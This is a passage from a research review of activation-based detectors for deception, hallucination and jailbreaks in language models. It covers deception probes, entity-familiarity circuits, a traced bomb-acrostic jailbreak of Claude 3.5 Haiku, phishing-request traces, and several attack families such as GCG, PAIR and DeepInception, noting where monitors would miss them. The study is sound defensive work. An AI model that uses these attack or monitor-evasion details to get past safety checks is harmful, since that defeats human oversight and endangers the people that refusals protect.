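A common way to build a deception probe is to give the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once to be deceptive, and train the probe to tell the two runs apart. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B IT. The standard probe, trained on about 200 simple facts, had an average AUROC of 0.689. Probes trained directly on each dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, which leaves almost no room for a graph to improve on them.

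The scores behind that average vary widely. The standard probe scored 0.984 on a dataset where the instructions explicitly told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on one where the model lied about known facts under pressure. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. The team trained 2,000 probes with different settings to find out what affected performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts used.

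Better instructions helped somewhat, with the best single probe, chosen on validation data, averaging 0.721. Choosing the most suitable probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797 and the score on lies under pressure from 0.374 to 0.697. But the team made that choice after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is closer to an upper limit for these probes than to the score a user could expect.

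Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, moved probes between three kinds of deception: false answers given on instruction, deception while playing a character, and statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Gemma 3 27B:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
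|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Some transfers worked better in smaller models. At four billion parameters, the role-play probe scored 0.874 and 0.854 on the other two kinds. Across all four model sizes, transfer scores between kinds ranged from 0.147 to 0.874. Reading a different layer did not help. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a similarly wide range for logistic probes, with AUROCs from 0.31 to 0.84 across several types of lie.

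Changes of style were easier to fix. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to chance when the model answered like a pirate, in slang or in other unusual styles. Kumar then added four of the eight styles to the training data, and the new probe averaged 0.983 on the other four, so the hidden state already contained the necessary information. Graphs would need to be compared with this retrained probe, since a graph that beat only the original probe might be no better than a probe trained on more varied data.

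It is less clear what these probes detect. In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes separated these examples from the honest ones just as well as they separated real lies, so they may be detecting the instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself. The study has a single author and covers one family of models, but the same ambiguity affects any dataset built by instructing models to lie.

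Attackers can also defeat activation-based detectors by optimising inputs, or the model's training, against them. None of these studies includes a comparable test of a graph-based detector.

### Hallucination detectors that read every layer and token

How well a probe detects hallucinations depends heavily on the layer and token it reads. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for many combinations of layer and token in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On questions about film roles, using Mistral-7B's best position in either of the other two models gave an AUROC about 0.07 lower than using that model's own best position.

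The ACT-ViT detector avoids having to choose a layer and token by reading the hidden states of all layers and output tokens together. If a model has L layers and a hidden state of D numbers, an answer of N tokens gives a block of L × N × D numbers, called an activation tensor. ACT-ViT treats this block as an image, with layers and tokens as its height and width and hidden-state values in place of colours. It first shrinks the layer-token grid to 8 × 100 by keeping the highest value in each region. A linear adapter for each model then maps the hidden states to a shared format, because their size and meaning differ between models. Finally, a vision transformer, a network originally designed for images, divides the grid into patches and combines them into a prediction.

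The tests covered five datasets for each of the three models. ACT-ViT beat the best earlier method on 14 of the 15 combinations, by 0.005 to 0.071, and lost by 0.006 on the other. The AUROCs on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, show where the gains came from:

| Model | Best single-position probe | Plain network on the whole tensor | ACT-ViT, trained on this set only | ACT-ViT, trained on all 15 sets |
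|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.827 | 0.784 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.880 | 0.876 |

The plain network received the same layers and tokens as ACT-ViT, but on two of the three models it did worse than a probe at one well-chosen position. On this dataset, reading more layers and tokens helped consistently only with ACT-ViT's image-like structure. A graph classifier can also read many layers and tokens, so ACT-ViT is a more informative baseline for it than a single-position probe.

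To test transfer, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on 14 combinations of model and dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for all 15. Without any labels from the missing combination, ACT-ViT beat the best detector based on output probabilities in 13 of 15 cases, once by 0.37. The training data still included the same dataset as answered by the other two models, which made the test easier. The team did not compare ACT-ViT with an ordinary probe, which they consider impossible for an unseen dataset, though the deception studies moved probes between datasets of the same model without difficulty. They did include probes when they allowed some labelled answers from the missing combination. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, ACT-ViT outperformed a probe trained on 10,000 of these answers with only about 1,000.

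ACT-ViT can also transfer to a new model, which a standard probe can't do. The team trained it on two models, then froze the vision transformer and fitted only a new linear adapter for a third. It beat both standard probes and output probabilities in 13 of 15 cases. Fitting the adapter still requires labelled answers from the new model.

Other researchers have since retested ACT-ViT. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.89 on two datasets when all answers to a question stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data. Splitting by answer raised the scores by about 0.02 to 0.06. The paper also measured how well ACT-ViT ranks different answers to the same question. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ACT-ViT scored 0.785 on this measure, compared with 0.854 originally.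 Some of the original score must have come from recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. The paper's own method, LOTUS, did better than ACT-ViT.

Probes don't always beat simpler signals such as the model's output confidence. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B, Bar-Shalom and colleagues' best measure of output confidence scored 0.675, well below the probe's 0.806. But in *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence beat activation probes on all six models with more than 410 million parameters, by 0.087 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.157 on Pythia-6.9B. New detectors should therefore be compared with both probes and output confidence. The probes in that study had the advantage of working early. In models above about a billion parameters, their signal was strongest before the model had written anything. However, shifting the activations along the probe's direction corrected none of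 the hallucinations in any of the seven models tested.

*Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out with Deep Learning*, the ACT-ViT team's overview of its work, describes CHARM, a detector that builds a graph by linking two tokens whenever the attention between them exceeds a threshold. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, then predicts which tokens belong to a hallucination. On several benchmarks, CHARM outperformed earlier detectors based on activations or attention. Its graphs can also include each token's activations, so the result suggests that links between tokens can be useful alongside activations. Unlike the links in an attribution graph, these links record only the amount of attention between tokens, not how much that attention contributed to the answer.

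## Tracing hallucinations about people and facts

Researchers have used both individual features and attribution graphs to study false answers about named people and things. In November 2024, Ferrando and colleagues reported features for familiar and unfamiliar names in small open models. Four months later, Lindsey and colleagues published a circuit in which similar features help determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or declines. The circuit implies that a detector based on familiarity will miss many false answers, and later measurements on other models support this.

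### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues began with Michael Batkin, a name Claude 3.5 Haiku has no information about. Run as a plain text predictor, without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Guessing is reasonable for a text predictor, since such a sentence almost always continues with a sport. In the chat format, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, discourages such guesses. To see how, the team traced the first word of the apology.

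In the graph, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, while "can't answer" features push it towards an apology and have the stronger effect on this prompt. The "can't answer" features get input from ordinary dialogue features, so the model seems to decline by default. They also get input from "unknown name" features, which respond to the tokens of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names, and so are probably also active by default whenever a name appears.

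When the team asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate the "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the default.

The Karpathy hallucination came from this suppression misfiring. With the default suppressed, the model guesses, and a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep-learning researcher. The model declined to name papers by the less famous researcher, Josh Batson, who is one of the study's authors. His name activated none of the "known answer" features.

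The team then changed the features' activations in the original model:

| Question | Normal response | Intervention | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Increase "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Increase "unknown name" | Still does not decline |
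| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Increase "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Strongly suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit the circuit, but the "unknown name" features should have made the model decline to answer about Jordan and did not. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

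The researchers chose these prompts because tracing had revealed something interesting, which they estimate happens for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe their case studies as existence proofs and a biased sample. The experiments therefore don't show how many of the model's hallucinations come from misplaced recognition.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues used many more examples. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters to complete facts about them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

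They then ran SAEs on the hidden state at the last token of each name and gave every feature a separation score:

s = (share of known entities on which the feature is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. For "unknown entity" features, the subtraction is reversed. The researchers selected the features whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, so a feature that worked only for films would not qualify. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known entity" feature was active on the film title *12 Angry Men*, and the best "unknown entity" feature was active on the invented title *20 Angry Men*. Scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

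To test whether the features affect behaviour, the team steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to the hidden state. When steered with the "unknown entity" feature, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the "known entity" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. When the team edited the weights so that no component could write along the "unknown entity" direction, refusals fell sharply. Effects in the larger models were similar but weaker.

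These experiments support the same general account as the Haiku graphs, and they add a step that the graphs could not show because their attention patterns were frozen. Some of Gemma's attention heads retrieve facts about an entity from its name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown entity" feature reduced this attention even for known entities.

### Whether the model relies on these features

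A change in behaviour under steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature, especially when the added vector is about twice as long as the hidden state, as it was here. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) repeated the experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 400 questions about unknown entities, full-strength steering with the "unknown entity" feature raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

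They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a value near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so there may have been no effect. Setting it to the much higher value that the original steering produces raised the share by 12 points.

Che and Li also swapped feature values between the two questions in each of 148 matched pairs. The model declined 27.7 percentage points more often when the entity was unknown. Copying the "unknown entity" feature's value from the unknown entity to the known one reproduced 12% of this difference, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. For the "known entity" feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

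A test with alternative names suggests that the relevant information lies in the hidden state but outside the "known entity" feature. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points.

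The researchers also tested a hidden-state direction, calculated as the difference between the average states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value into questions about known entities reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but removing it from questions about unknown ones eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% and removal eliminated 61%. Familiarity therefore seems to influence whether these models answer, but through more than one SAE feature and possibly by several routes. Later components may also compensate for a change at a single token, which would make the removal effects look too small.

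Researchers in two other studies had trouble controlling hallucinations through such features. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of made-up entities and on no real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused. Che and Li also cite a replication by Vicentino on a Qwen model, where steering one feature did not improve calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) and removing several features increased hallucination.

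None of this directly refutes the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model in which the interventions changed groups of transcoder features. But those interventions share the weakness that Che and Li identified. To inhibit a feature, Lindsey and colleagues typically set it to a negative multiple of its original value, although these features are never negative in normal operation. Swapping natural values between the Karpathy and Batson prompts would test the circuit more strictly.

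### Familiar names and false answers

The entity features distinguish known from unknown entities fairly well. On 800 held-out entities, Che and Li measured an AUROC of 0.874 for the "known entity" feature and 0.745 for the "unknown entity" feature. But a model can often recall only some facts about an entity. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), Gemma 2 2B got at least one fact right and at least one wrong for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities. A feature that responds only to the entity's name can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones for these entities. Ferrando and colleagues had excluded many such entities when they discarded the middle group.

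A probe can also score perfectly because the test is easy. One by Galeone and colleagues separated real from made-up entities with an AUROC of 1.0, but the questions used obviously invented names such as "Norlandia". The size of the name's embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer, was enough to get 83% right.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts false answers directly. They compared features on correct and incorrect answers to questions that the older chat model Gemma 2B IT had not refused, using the hidden state just before the answer began. The best feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Unlike the entity features, this feature can in principle respond to the whole question. The test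 left out basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them.

The best evidence on cases like Karpathy's comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which divides hallucinations by how much the answer depended on the subject's name. Barack Obama has strong links to Chicago, for example, so a model may correctly complete a sentence about where he studied with "Chicago" and then wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace, which the researchers call an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination is closer to a blind guess, like Batkin's pickleball.

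To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. A hallucination counted as associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers, and compared them with two simpler signals. These are the AUROCs:

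| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

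Part of this gap comes from the labels, because the researchers used attention to define the two groups. This affects the attention probe most, but the score also fell steeply for the probe on the subject's hidden state, which uses a different part of the computation. Still, 0.69 is clearly above chance, and unlike ACT-ViT, none of these probes uses every layer and token, so a better activation-based detector may exist.

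The results also give some reason to doubt that edges would solve the problem. Blocking attention from a name measures roughly what an attribution graph estimates along the paths from that name to the answer. By definition, every associated hallucination depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, so a detector that looked for a weak connection between name and answer would miss them. Other parts of the graph might still differ, such as the features that identify which fact the question asks for, but Cheang and colleagues did not build attribution graphs.

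Associated hallucinations are more common for popular subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. For the most viewed subjects, 52% were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones. A detector that caught every unassociated hallucination and no associated ones would therefore catch 99% of the errors about obscure subjects (94 of every 95) but only 71% of the errors about popular subjects (34 of every 48), which people probably ask about more often.

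Training the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After training on examples of unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA refused 82% of new cases of that kind, but after training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new associated cases.

### From the circuit to a detector

No published study appears to have turned the known-entity circuit into a hallucination detector and measured its error rate. *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (2025) outlines a related test but does not carry it out. The test would score a traced fact-retrieval circuit on answerable questions and on prompts designed to cause hallucinations. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) classifies answers from their attribution graphs, but it looks for a different failure, in which an answer is unfaithful to the documents the model received. *Neural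 Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHARM, which uses links based on attention rather than the traced circuit.

In the Haiku prompts, the "known" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan and inactive for Batson, so intermediate activity might indicate that the model recognises a name without having the fact. But this pattern comes from only three people, and Jordan is much more famous than Karpathy and came with an easier question. To find the false-positive rate, researchers would need many questions about people roughly as well known as Karpathy, including questions the model answers correctly, since intermediate activity may be just as common on those. In LLaMA-3-8B, the hidden states for subjects' names had almost the same average size in associated hallucinations as in correct answers. This makes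 a simple difference in strength less likely, although size is only a rough substitute for the activity of particular features.

A detector built from the circuit would also have to beat a probe that already works on long answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes them. The probes use the raw hidden state instead of the entity features. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90.

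These probes read the answer's tokens, so they can respond to a false paper title as well as to the name in the question, whereas the "known entity" features respond mainly to the name. Another language model produced the labels with the help of web search, so they are imperfect. When the team inserted errors into Wikipedia passages, this labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. An overall AUROC can also hide poor performance on familiar subjects, so Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for associated and unassociated hallucinations.

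## Jailbreak studies, from single traces to prompt samples

A chat model normally refuses harmful requests, so researchers can trace a refusal and a jailbreak and look for the step that changed. In the most detailed trace, of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a threshold on a "harmful request" feature would have missed the attack at first but probably caught it a few words into the answer. Studies of many prompts have had less clear results. One used graph measurements to predict which attacks succeed, but its best measurement no longer predicted success on a larger sample.

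### A traced jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Anthropic team that traced the Karpathy hallucination also traced a jailbreak that partly works on the same model. The prompt hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of a harmless phrase and asks the model to put the word together and immediately explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and one sentence of instructions, then declined to continue. When the team asked directly how to make a bomb, the model refused from the start.

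The graph of the direct request shows how the model normally produces a refusal. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons, which combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features. These activate features for dangerous requests, which combine with features for ordinary dialogue to activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals. This group promotes "I", the usual first word of the model's refusals.

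In the jailbreak, this chain didn't start because the model had not worked out the hidden word before writing it. The graph shows several separate operations, each taking one initial and making outputs with that letter more likely. Their effects combine only in the output probabilities, and nothing earlier in the graph represents the whole word. The model's spelling mistakes fit this account. It almost always got the first three letters right but got the ending wrong about 10% of the time.

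The model also didn't refuse right after writing the word. By then its features for bombs and for a request for instructions were active, but its "making a bomb" features were not. The graphs for the next few words mainly show copying and grammar. The researchers suspected that the model's attention heads had not connected the word in its own answer with the request in the user's message. To test this, they activated a "making a bomb" feature on the word at ten times the level it later reached. The harmful-request features became active, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features, at any strength they tried, raised the probability of a refusal to at most 6%.

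The team found this explanation by comparing the jailbreak with the direct request. The graph alone could not have supplied it, because the problem was a feature that attention had failed to activate.

The model then restated the request in its own words, and the "making a bomb" features rose to roughly 80% of their level on the direct request. At that point, it still had only about a 5% chance of stopping to refuse. One word later, about 30% of its continuations avoided giving real instructions. After it named an ingredient, it almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence, apparently because stopping earlier would have been ungrammatical or inconsistent.

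The end of the sentence let the model begin refusing. Features for the start of a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to promote "However", the first word of the refusal. If so, an answer with no sentence breaks should delay the refusal, and a version of the attack that discouraged punctuation was somewhat more effective. Switching off the "new sentence" features while attention was frozen made the model mostly skip "However" and refuse outright, but the model kept complying when attention was free to change in response. The main effect of a new sentence therefore seems to come through changes in attention, which the graph doesn't show.

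### What a "harmful request" feature would have shown

The team reported how active the relevant features were at several points, relative to the direct request:

| Point in the exchange | Feature activity | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | About 2% for two features related to harmful requests or refusals, and 30% for a less specific one | Spelled out the word |
| The word "bomb" in the answer | About 30% and 10% for the two most relevant features | Restated the request |
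| The restated request | About 80% for "making a bomb" features, which feed the harmful-request features | Gave instructions |
| Start of the next sentence | Harmful-request features active and promoting "However" | Declined to continue |

A detector that raises an alarm when a feature reaches half of its level on the direct request would miss this attack if it checked only the prompt. If it kept checking as the model wrote, it would probably raise the alarm at the restated request, before the instructions begin and most of a sentence before the model's own refusal. This is uncertain because the 80% figure is for the "making a bomb" features, and the team gives no figure for the harmful-request features at that point. A 25% threshold would trigger the alarm sooner, but nobody has measured how many harmless requests would also trigger it.

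As in the earlier worked example, tracing a few prompts would be enough to show which features to monitor. Here, tracing also shows that the detector has to check the answer as well as the prompt. The features would be a good sign that a request is harmful, but they would not reliably predict whether the model will comply, because it kept complying after they became active.

The team also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential in refusals, so there is no single "harmful request" feature to monitor. The features fell loosely into groups by meaning. The trace covers only one jailbreak, and the researchers expect others to work through different mechanisms.

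### A refusal with an unexpected cause

A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a failed version of the attack that writes the forbidden word as separate letters instead of hiding it in a phrase. The researchers planned to use this prompt as a baseline. The model refused it, as it had refused the direct request, but the graphs for the two prompts differed. In the new graph, the bomb features fed the harmful-request features directly, and the researchers found no feature specific to making a bomb.

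If the verb "make" had little influence, the model should refuse even when the request is harmless. The researchers changed the prompt to ask how to detect a bomb, and the model still refused, saying it would not give advice about creating explosives. It also refused a plain question about detecting a bomb when the word was spelled out in this way, but answered the same question when the word was hidden in initials. The researchers used the graph to find a fault they were not looking for, then confirmed it with ordinary tests of the model's responses. A detector that recorded only whether the model refused the original attack would have counted the refusal as a success.

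The graph did not show why the model refused. Tracing back from the early harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes. One bomb feature promoted several harmful-request features, but it was more active on a harmless question about detecting a bomb, which the model answered. Any threshold on this feature that flagged the refused prompt would also have flagged the harmless question.

Some of the feature labels were also misleading. The examples in one public display suggested that a feature was specifically about making bombs, but they came from too narrow a dataset. When the researchers tried more varied text, the feature reached 115% of its highest displayed activation on a username containing "bomb", compared with 89% on a direct request for instructions. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting.

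### Traces of a small open model

Security companies have begun to try the method too. Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* (2025) argues that current security for AI agents monitors a model's inputs and outputs but never its internals. Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject and published the work as a blog post. The traces in Zenity Labs' *Appendix* use Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than those in most of the studies here.

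One trace compares two nearly identical requests for a phishing email. The model refused the first but complied with the second, which also asked for numbered steps. In the refusal, a feature that promotes the word "I" had the strongest influence against the compliant opening "Certainly". Reversing the sign of that feature lowered the probability of "I" from 91.8% to 6.2%, raised "Certainly" to 59.0% and made the model comply. Reversing a "regret" feature that feeds into the "I" feature also made the model comply. Two other features did so only when reversed together, so testing features one at a time would have missed them.

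These interventions show how the model produced its refusal, but they don't explain why asking for numbered steps prevented it. The extra words activated features for lists and bullet points, but the model still complied when the researcher reversed those features.

In a second case, a claim of authorisation got the model to partly comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Doubling one feature restored a strong refusal, but nobody could interpret the feature, and Zenity Labs notes that it might only be correlated with the real cause hidden in the error nodes. Error nodes were a serious problem in all three graphs. The graphs' replacement scores, which measure the share of influence from prompt to output that runs through features instead of error nodes, were only 0.28 to 0.35.

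### Probes and attention heads across seven attacks

Single traces can't show how common a mechanism is. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) covers seven attack methods and five chat models: two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, and two sizes of Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama. The attacks succeeded 22% to 45% of the time on the Llama models and 43% to 68% of the time on Vicuna. The team used another model to identify successes, then checked them by hand.

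To test whether the models represented the attacks as harmful, the team trained three kinds of probe at each layer, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The data were 200 harmful requests and a harmless rewording of each, and none of the training prompts were jailbreaks. In the smaller Llama 2 model, accuracy on held-out prompts approached 99% from about the tenth layer on.

On jailbreaks, most of the probes in roughly the first ten layers gave a high probability of "safe". Probes in those layers were also less accurate on plain prompts, so this isn't strong evidence that the model represented the attacks as safe. The later layers are more informative. In the smaller Llama 2, the probes classified three of the attacks as safe at every layer. They classified two others as harmful by the last layers, but those attacks still succeeded. Late-layer probes like these could therefore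 catch some successful attacks but would miss others. The misses may be due to the prompts used to train the probes, since Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent probe, which had jailbreaks in its training data, did much better on unfamiliar ones.

The paper's circuit analysis is simpler than an attribution graph. For each attention head and MLP layer, it measures how much the component's output directly favours a refusal word over a compliant one:

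refusal score = F(x) · (u₋ − u₊)

where F(x) is the component's output, and u₋ and u₊ are the vectors that turn a hidden state into scores for words such as "Sorry" and "Sure". There are no edges between components, so the analysis doesn't show what made a component active. In the smaller Llama 2, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusals and one in layer 26 contributed most to compliance. The table gives their average activity in that model. The scale sets the refusal head to 1 on plain harmful prompts and the compliance head to 1 on plain harmless ones.

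| Prompt | Type of attack | Compliance head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | None | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful | None | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | Adds a computer-optimised string | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | Has another model refine the prompt | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a prompt template | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| GPTFuzz | Evolves a prompt template | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the request inside another task | 1.00 | 0.38 |
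| CodeChameleon | Encrypts the request | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| DeepInception | Nests the request in fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The measurements in He et al. don't support their conclusion that all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen compliance components. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head almost as active as it was on a plain harmful request, and AutoDAN and GPTFuzz barely changed the compliance head. In the smaller Vicuna model, the refusal head also stayed at full strength for ReNeLLM, GPTFuzz and CodeChameleon. Some attacks seem to suppress refusal and others to overpower it, and which attacks do which depends on the model. In the smaller Llama 2 model, a threshold of 0.7 on the refusal head would catch the average GCG, PAIR or AutoDAN prompt but miss the average prompt from the other four attacks.

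The probes and the heads mostly agree. In the five models, the correlation between the probe's estimate that a prompt was safe and the compliance head's activity minus the refusal head's was between 0.64 and 0.79, so each measurement accounts for about 41% to 62% of the variation in the other. Some agreement was inevitable because the researchers chose the refusal and compliance words from the probe's own direction, and the heads write to the same hidden state that later probes read.

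The exceptions are mainly prompts that the model first refused and then answered. At the same level of head activity, the probe scored these as more harmful than prompts the model answered immediately. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few words, then faded, and the model began to help. As in the Haiku trace, a detector that checked only the first word would have been misleading, here because the refusal did not last.

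The paper proposes monitoring both signals to detect jailbreaks but doesn't test the idea. Because the signals are correlated, monitoring both may add little over monitoring one. The DeepInception example is a stronger reason for doubt. Its probe and head readings closely resembled those of a harmless prompt throughout the answer, so a detector limited to these signals could hardly catch it without also flagging harmless prompts. The correlation also covers prompts that the model eventually answered, so it can't show whether either signal separates successful attacks from failed ones.

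### Comparing graphs of benign and attack prompts

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared successful attacks with failed ones. They paired 30 attack prompts with benign prompts, built attribution graphs for both on Llama-2-7B-chat and measured how the graphs differed. The attacks, four of which succeeded, included instructions to ignore the rules, role-play, and prompts that move from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea.

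The team matched features between the two graphs by the similarity of their activations and calculated four measurements. Graph deviation is the share of nodes without a match. Safety suppression counts features whose activation falls by more than half under the attack, and attack emergence counts active features that appear only in the attack graph. The fourth, path rerouting, uses the edges. The strength of a path p is the product of its edge weights, and its rerouting is

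R(p) = |A_attack(p) − A_benign(p)| / (A_benign(p) + ε)

where A is the path's strength in each graph and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score for a pair is the average over the 20 strongest paths in the benign graph. If a path has edges of 2 and 0.5 in the benign graph, its strength is 1.0. If the attack changes the edges to 1 and 0.4, the strength falls to 0.4 and the rerouting is 0.6.

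These are the correlations between each measurement and the success of the attack:

| Measurement | Correlation (r) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
| Safety suppression | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |
| Attack emergence | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |

Only path rerouting had a correlation with a significant p-value. This looks like evidence that edges are more informative than activations, since suppression and emergence depend only on the features. Wagle and colleagues argue that successful attacks route around safety features instead of switching them off.

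The statistics are too weak to support that conclusion. The paper states that only rerouting has a confidence interval that excludes zero, but the intervals for graph deviation and safety suppression also exclude it, even though their p-values are far from significant. With only four successes, neither the intervals nor the p-values are very reliable. The intervals for rerouting and emergence also overlap widely, and the paper doesn't test whether one correlation is larger than the other.

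The results also depend on how the team labelled four short answers. The team judged success from the first ten tokens, and two of the "successes" open with cautious wording that often begins a refusal. The team reports that the model then gave technical content in both cases. If these two were really refusals, the correlation for rerouting would fall from 0.46 to about 0.23.

### The 0.8 cut-off

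All four successful attacks came from a group of 11 prompts that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one. In this group, the successes had rerouting scores of 0.88 to 1.49 and the failures had scores of 0.12 to 0.67, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates them. If rerouting were unrelated to success, the four successes would have a 1 in 330 chance of getting the four highest scores.

Wagle and colleagues chose the cut-off for that calculation after seeing the scores. They also added one of the successful prompts to the group by hand, after their keyword rules had put it in another category. The calculation would have been persuasive if they had fixed both the group and the cut-off in advance. They acknowledge that the pattern needs to be repeated on more data.

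The cut-off also fails across the full set of 30 pairs. The mean and standard deviation that the paper reports for the full set imply that the other 19 pairs had an average score of about 0.63 and a standard deviation of about 0.47. If all 19 scores lay between 0 and 0.8, their standard deviation could not exceed about 0.33. At least one must therefore have been above 0.8, although all 19 attacks failed. Avoiding such false alarms would require knowing the type of attack before applying the cut-off.

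### Interventions and missing layers

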